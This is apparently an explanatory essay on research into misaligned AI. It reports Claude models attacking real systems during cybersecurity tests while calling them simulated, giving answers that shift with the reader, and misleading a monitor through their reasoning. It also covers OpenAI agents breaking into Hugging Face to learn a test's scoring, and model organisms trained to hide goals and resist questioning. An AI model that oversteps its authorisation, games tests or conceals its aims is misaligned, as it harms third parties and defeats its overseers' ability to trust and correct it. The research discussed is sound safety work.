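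In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, which would make the attacks mistakes. In September, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

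The investigators replayed parts of the records with changes and watched what the models did next. The three models they examined most closely gave very different results:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against it from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. |
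| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It stopped in 5.5% of replays from the point where it had recognised a real company. It always stopped if its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, and never if it began with one that the situation was simulated. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Stronger evidence that the target was real did not clearly change its behaviour. An unmistakable statement that it was real stopped the original plan every time. |

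Opus 4.7 is the easiest to understand. It knew that the company was real, so making this more obvious could not change its behaviour, which depended on whether it thought it had permission. It wrongly thought it did, but had hardly considered the question. When the investigators asked who had authorised the attack on a real company, it always conceded that nobody had. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

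Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more hesitant. In one set of replays, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without added evidence and 88% with it. It went ahead with harmful steps about 45% of the time in both cases.

The investigators also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

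That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies saw the evidence without the earlier instructions. Those instructions said that the model had no internet access, which gave it some reason to suspect that an apparently real website was fake. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learnt to assume they are in one when they are unsure. But an honest assumption of this kind would not explain why Mythos 5 carried on after writing that the target might be real.

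The AI's answers to questions were inconsistent too. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it usually took the admission back. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases.

Michael Smith holds that beliefs tend to give way to contrary perceptions. If so, "this is a simulation" was hardly a belief, since it survived nearly everything the model saw. It was not a mere pretence either, because the model dropped its original plan when told unmistakably that the target was real, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have been unwilling to attack a target it knew was real, but willing to attack one that might well be real. The definitions of misalignment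 and mistake don't settle how to classify this behaviour, which Anthropic treats as misalignment.

The company did not find that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own products. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records and its staff for a separate investigation.

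METR had already investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another cybersecurity test. It reported in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the test would be scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test and proposes further experiments, such as telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching closely. If it then misbehaves less, this would be evidence that it knows they would disapprove. But the announcement might also remind a careless model to think about what the researchers want, so a drop in misbehaviour would not show whether the model already knew.

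### When the model suspects a test

Investigators can't safely repeat a real intrusion, so they have to simulate one. Anthropic ran 150 simulated versions of a cybersecurity test with each of several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was correct because the whole environment was simulated. We therefore can't tell from these runs how often the models would do the same if they thought everything was real.

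A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes worked out which bad action a test was designed to detect and then deliberately took it. In the funding email case, results were nearly the same whether or not the model mentioned that it might be in a test. This is reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

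Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the question, even when the model writes a lot about tests. OpenAI reports that late in one training process, a model reasoned so elaborately about the test or training it was in that researchers had difficulty telling whether it thought it was being evaluated.

The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators who start by reading the chain of thought could be misled in the same way, so they need tests that do not depend on it.

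Other methods examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used tools that turn this activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools described the environment as real. But their output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence.

### Whether models have beliefs and goals at all

All these investigations assume that the model believed or wanted something. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda questioned this in 2025, in work on detecting deception by AI models. According to Gupta and colleagues, the three argue that many apparently deceptive acts may be reflex responses to cues rather than strategic choices, and that it is often unclear which beliefs to attribute to a model. Researchers who check whether a model states something it "knows" to be false still have to establish what it knows.

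Gupta and colleagues list four possible explanations for the same behaviour. The model may be following unclear instructions, playing a role, applying a habit that training has rewarded, such as "finish the task", or pursuing a goal of its own. They want researchers to say which of the first three their experiments have ruled out, though they don't deny that a model could have its own goal.

In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, raises the further possibility that a model has a belief at one point in a text and lacks it at another, or that one part of the model drives an action while another part represents that action as bad. If so, asking whether the model knew it was doing wrong may be like asking whether a committee knew something when only some of its members did.

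The investigators reply that they don't need to settle what happens inside the model. They define a motive as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. On this view, Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy if "it avoids effort" predicts what it does in this task and in others, whatever mechanism is responsible.

This makes the question easier to test. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and the researchers found it very hard to prevent this by changing the instructions. But it mostly stopped cheating when its opponent was human. A description of its motives has to fit both facts, so "it will do anything to win" is too simple.

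The reply works better for motives than for knowledge, and the distinction between misalignment and mistake depends on knowledge. We could treat knowledge the same way and say that a model knows something if assuming so helps explain what it does across many situations. Mythos 5 would then be a difficult case, because neither "it knew" nor "it did not know" summarises its behaviour well. It judged the evidence correctly when it saw each piece alone, misjudged it during the task, and gave different answers about harm depending on who it thought would read them.

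The investigators accept that a single record may not be enough to answer the question. For example, some models tend to make their work look successful when it isn't, and it is unclear whether this is misalignment or a lack of ability. The investigators suggest looking at how the behaviour varies over many runs. If a model does this more often on hard tasks, lack of ability is a natural explanation, but doing it more often when nobody is checking is harder to explain as a mistake.

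## What is learnt from AI models given a hidden goal on purpose?

Nobody knows for certain what the models were aiming at in the intrusions that Anthropic reported. If one method indicates that Mythos 5 knew its target was real and another indicates that it did not, we can't tell which method is wrong. Researchers therefore also create cases where they think they know the answer, by training a model to have a particular flaw or hidden goal, and then test whether a method can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", a term from biology for a species, such as the fruit fly, that scientists study to learn about other species.

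### Planting a goal and hiding it

Companies train AI models partly with reward models, which are separate models that score answers. These scores have systematic errors. For example, if a reward model scores answers too highly whenever they recommend bottled water, an AI model trained on those scores could learn to recommend bottled water whether or not this helps anyone.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of exploiting such errors. They did this in three stages:

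1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models.
2. They trained it to exploit some of these biases in its answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal the goal when people questioned it.

Anthropic later repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. *When are concealment features learned* studies the resulting model and describes the third stage as training to "resist interrogation".

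The second stage left out a few of the biases, but the finished model exploited those too, although they had appeared only in the documents. So it had learnt more than the specific behaviours trained in that stage. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider this some of the strongest evidence in the field that a model has adopted what its trainers tried to instil.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model. Three teams could search the training data and examine the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The fourth could only send the model messages. The first three teams found the goal, and the fourth did not.

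This suggests that access matters, but only one team worked without it. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained the documents used to plant the goal. A developer whose model had picked up a goal by accident would have no such documents to find.

People can investigate a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, it looked at a model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this with further tests. But success with one model organism doesn't show that a method will work on others.

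### Fifty-six models to investigate

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

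The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way or on 40,000 documents reporting that it did. To hide the behaviour, they got the model to confess, rewrote the confessions as answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and trained the model on those answers. In the stricter version, they also trained the model to avoid the original confessions.

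The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
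| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques in the middle of the table helped only when a second AI model thought up a wide range of inputs. Without that help, the investigator used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did. Pushing models towards honesty hindered the investigation because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

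Tools for examining internal activity helped with some models. With one version of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, and 14 with a tool that describes that activity in words. But the tools for continuing text and supplying opening words each led to success in 15.

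Even good evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri records described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real investigation, where the investigator has to decide which guess is right. Every model in AuditBench also had something to find, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. Anthropic included such models in a smaller test in January 2026. The auditors identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage its work, and did not flag the two harmless ones. But it had not trained the three to avoid detection, and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors make mistakes.

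### When the planting fails

Researchers who intend to plant a goal in a model can fail, just as Mara can fail to salt the soup. If they don't notice, they will judge every detection method by their false belief that the model has the goal. They would then count a method that correctly found nothing as having failed.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models against two criteria, set in advance, before using them. A model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out. It also had to show the behaviour much more often than the model it was built from, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter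 users, to agree with users who are wrong, and to favour Russia.

If those six had no hidden behaviour, a perfect method would find one in only 7 of the 13 models and score 54%. But failing the check doesn't prove that the planting failed completely. The preference for Russia is supposed to be subtle, so it might show in fewer than half of the answers. The flattering model may have failed because ordinary models also flatter people.

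Kane and colleagues tested smaller versions built from Qwen3-14B, while the main AuditBench results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all the Llama versions showed their trained behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This is encouraging, but six of the Qwen models failed a stricter test.

### Confessions from an innocent model

A model can say that it has a hidden goal when it doesn't. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four of them. For instance, it said that it had a hidden objective and a goal that it was not meant to disclose to users. But it denied having a "secret objective", which suggests that it was responding to the wording.

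They put the same questions to a copy of Llama trained to have the goal from the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The copy correctly said that it had a hidden objective, but the unmodified model gave the same answer, so the answer is not evidence of the planted goal.

Some of the answers were misleading. When both models were asked whether they had a hidden goal related to how they were scored, the unmodified model answered yes and the model trained to have such a goal answered no. The trained model also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

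How strong a confession is as evidence depends on the model. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours, the unmodified Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A confession from either Qwen model would therefore be better evidence, as long as that model is much more likely to confess when it has the behaviour.

A denial is also hard to interpret, because the model may not know that it is false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or just learnt to produce those words when asked. They examined seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

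They therefore trained 13 new models whose chains of thought stated the hidden belief. Some of these models treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the researchers set new tasks in which it would matter. For example, they asked the models to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar would show whether the speaker was male or female. The versions built from Qwen 3.6 27B, some trained to assume the user is a woman and others to assume a man, acted on the intended gender in 78% of such tasks.

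The researchers then tried four lie detectors on the new models. Three of them, which use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers, had worked well on models that had simply been told to lie. On the new models, two of these were close to guessing, and the third reached an accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth, an AI judge that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by keeping only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model organism is lying already requires some way of detecting its lies.

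### Traces left by the training

Even if researchers succeed in planting a goal, the model may be easier to investigate than one that developed the same goal naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after training on a narrow subject. They gave the models the first few words of random web pages, unrelated to that subject, and averaged the differences in activity. When they added the average difference to a trained model's activity, the model tended to write about the subject of its training.

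Training on sequences of numbers had given one of their models a preference for cats. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while adding the difference to its activity, it started to write about "cat coffee". An AI investigator with this kind of information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as investigators that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

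A method might therefore do well on model organisms because it detects the side effects of narrow training. Those side effects might be absent in a model that acquired a goal gradually, during long and varied training. Minder and colleagues think the side effects arise because all the training examples share a subject, which pushes the model towards that subject in every situation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the side effects, but in some cases the model then learnt the intended behaviour less well.

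Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly because of this problem, and the choice of method made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and the milder form of concealment, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on conversations and the stricter form. With the latter models, it did worse using 9 of the 12 extra tools than using conversation alone. Nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like a future model with a goal of its own, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing investigative methods on models trained in several ways.

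Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that careless training can also make a model harder to investigate. They re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with DPO, a method that compares better and worse answers, instead of having them imitate the right ones. This restored much of the lost ability. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more a tool that translates internal activity into words tended to improve at revealing the model's rule.

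They recommend checking a model organism's general abilities and the naturalness of its reasoning, as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour. They also suggest blending the trained model with the original:

New weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. Values in between preserve more of the original's abilities than the trained model does, but may weaken the planted behaviour.

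Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because in one set of models it made conversation worse and reasoning less natural. Minder and colleagues mixed in general text of the kind used in a model's first stage of training, so the two papers don't directly conflict. A bigger problem is Wang and colleagues' assumption that a realistic model organism should resemble the original model. That may be right for a small quirk, but a model that developed a goal over months of training might also have changed in many other ways.

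### A habit or a goal?

Researchers may also plant a behaviour without planting a goal. The AuditBench descriptions are mostly of behaviours, such as flattering people or inventing citations, and Sheshadri and colleagues checked only that the models showed them. A model might recommend bottled water out of habit, because certain questions trigger that response, or it might have the goal of getting a higher score. Researchers cannot tell the two apart as long as recommending bottled water raises the score.

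We can tell a habit from a goal by blocking the usual means. When Mara finds the sugar jar empty, she may well leave the soup as it is if she adds sugar out of habit, but she will look for honey if she wants it sweet. Similarly, researchers could tell the model that the reward model no longer favours bottled water but now overrates answers that end with a proverb. A model with only the habit should go on recommending bottled water, while one that aims for high scores should switch to ending its answers with proverbs.

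The experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close to this, because their model exploited biases that the second stage of its training had left out. But the documents it was trained on described those biases, so it might have acquired a broad habit of doing whatever they described. Ruling this out would require testing the model on a newly invented bias that no document mentioned. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama with the same planted goal, it answered that it would exploit a new bias if it learnt of one, while the unmodified Llama answered that it would not. Given the two models' other answers, it would be better to test their behaviour.

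Kane and colleagues test for a suspected behaviour by training a model on obvious examples of it while allowing only a small part of the model to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily. For the seven AuditBench models, they used examples of a related behaviour rather than the planted one. They trained the model that withholds help from people who might harm animals, for example, to push vegan food on people who had not asked for it. It learnt to do so more readily than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, and the AuditBench models also learnt more readily in the other six comparisons.

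This might mean that the model has something like a concern for animals, which can lead to more than one behaviour. But the researchers supplied the new behaviour, so the model did not have to find it. The model may also have learnt faster simply because both behaviours involve animals.

The test with the new bias could also give the wrong result. A model whose goal is high scores may fail to use proverbs because it can't work out how to include them, and it would then look like a model with only a habit. The researchers should therefore first ask it openly to get the highest score it can, and check that it can exploit the new bias.
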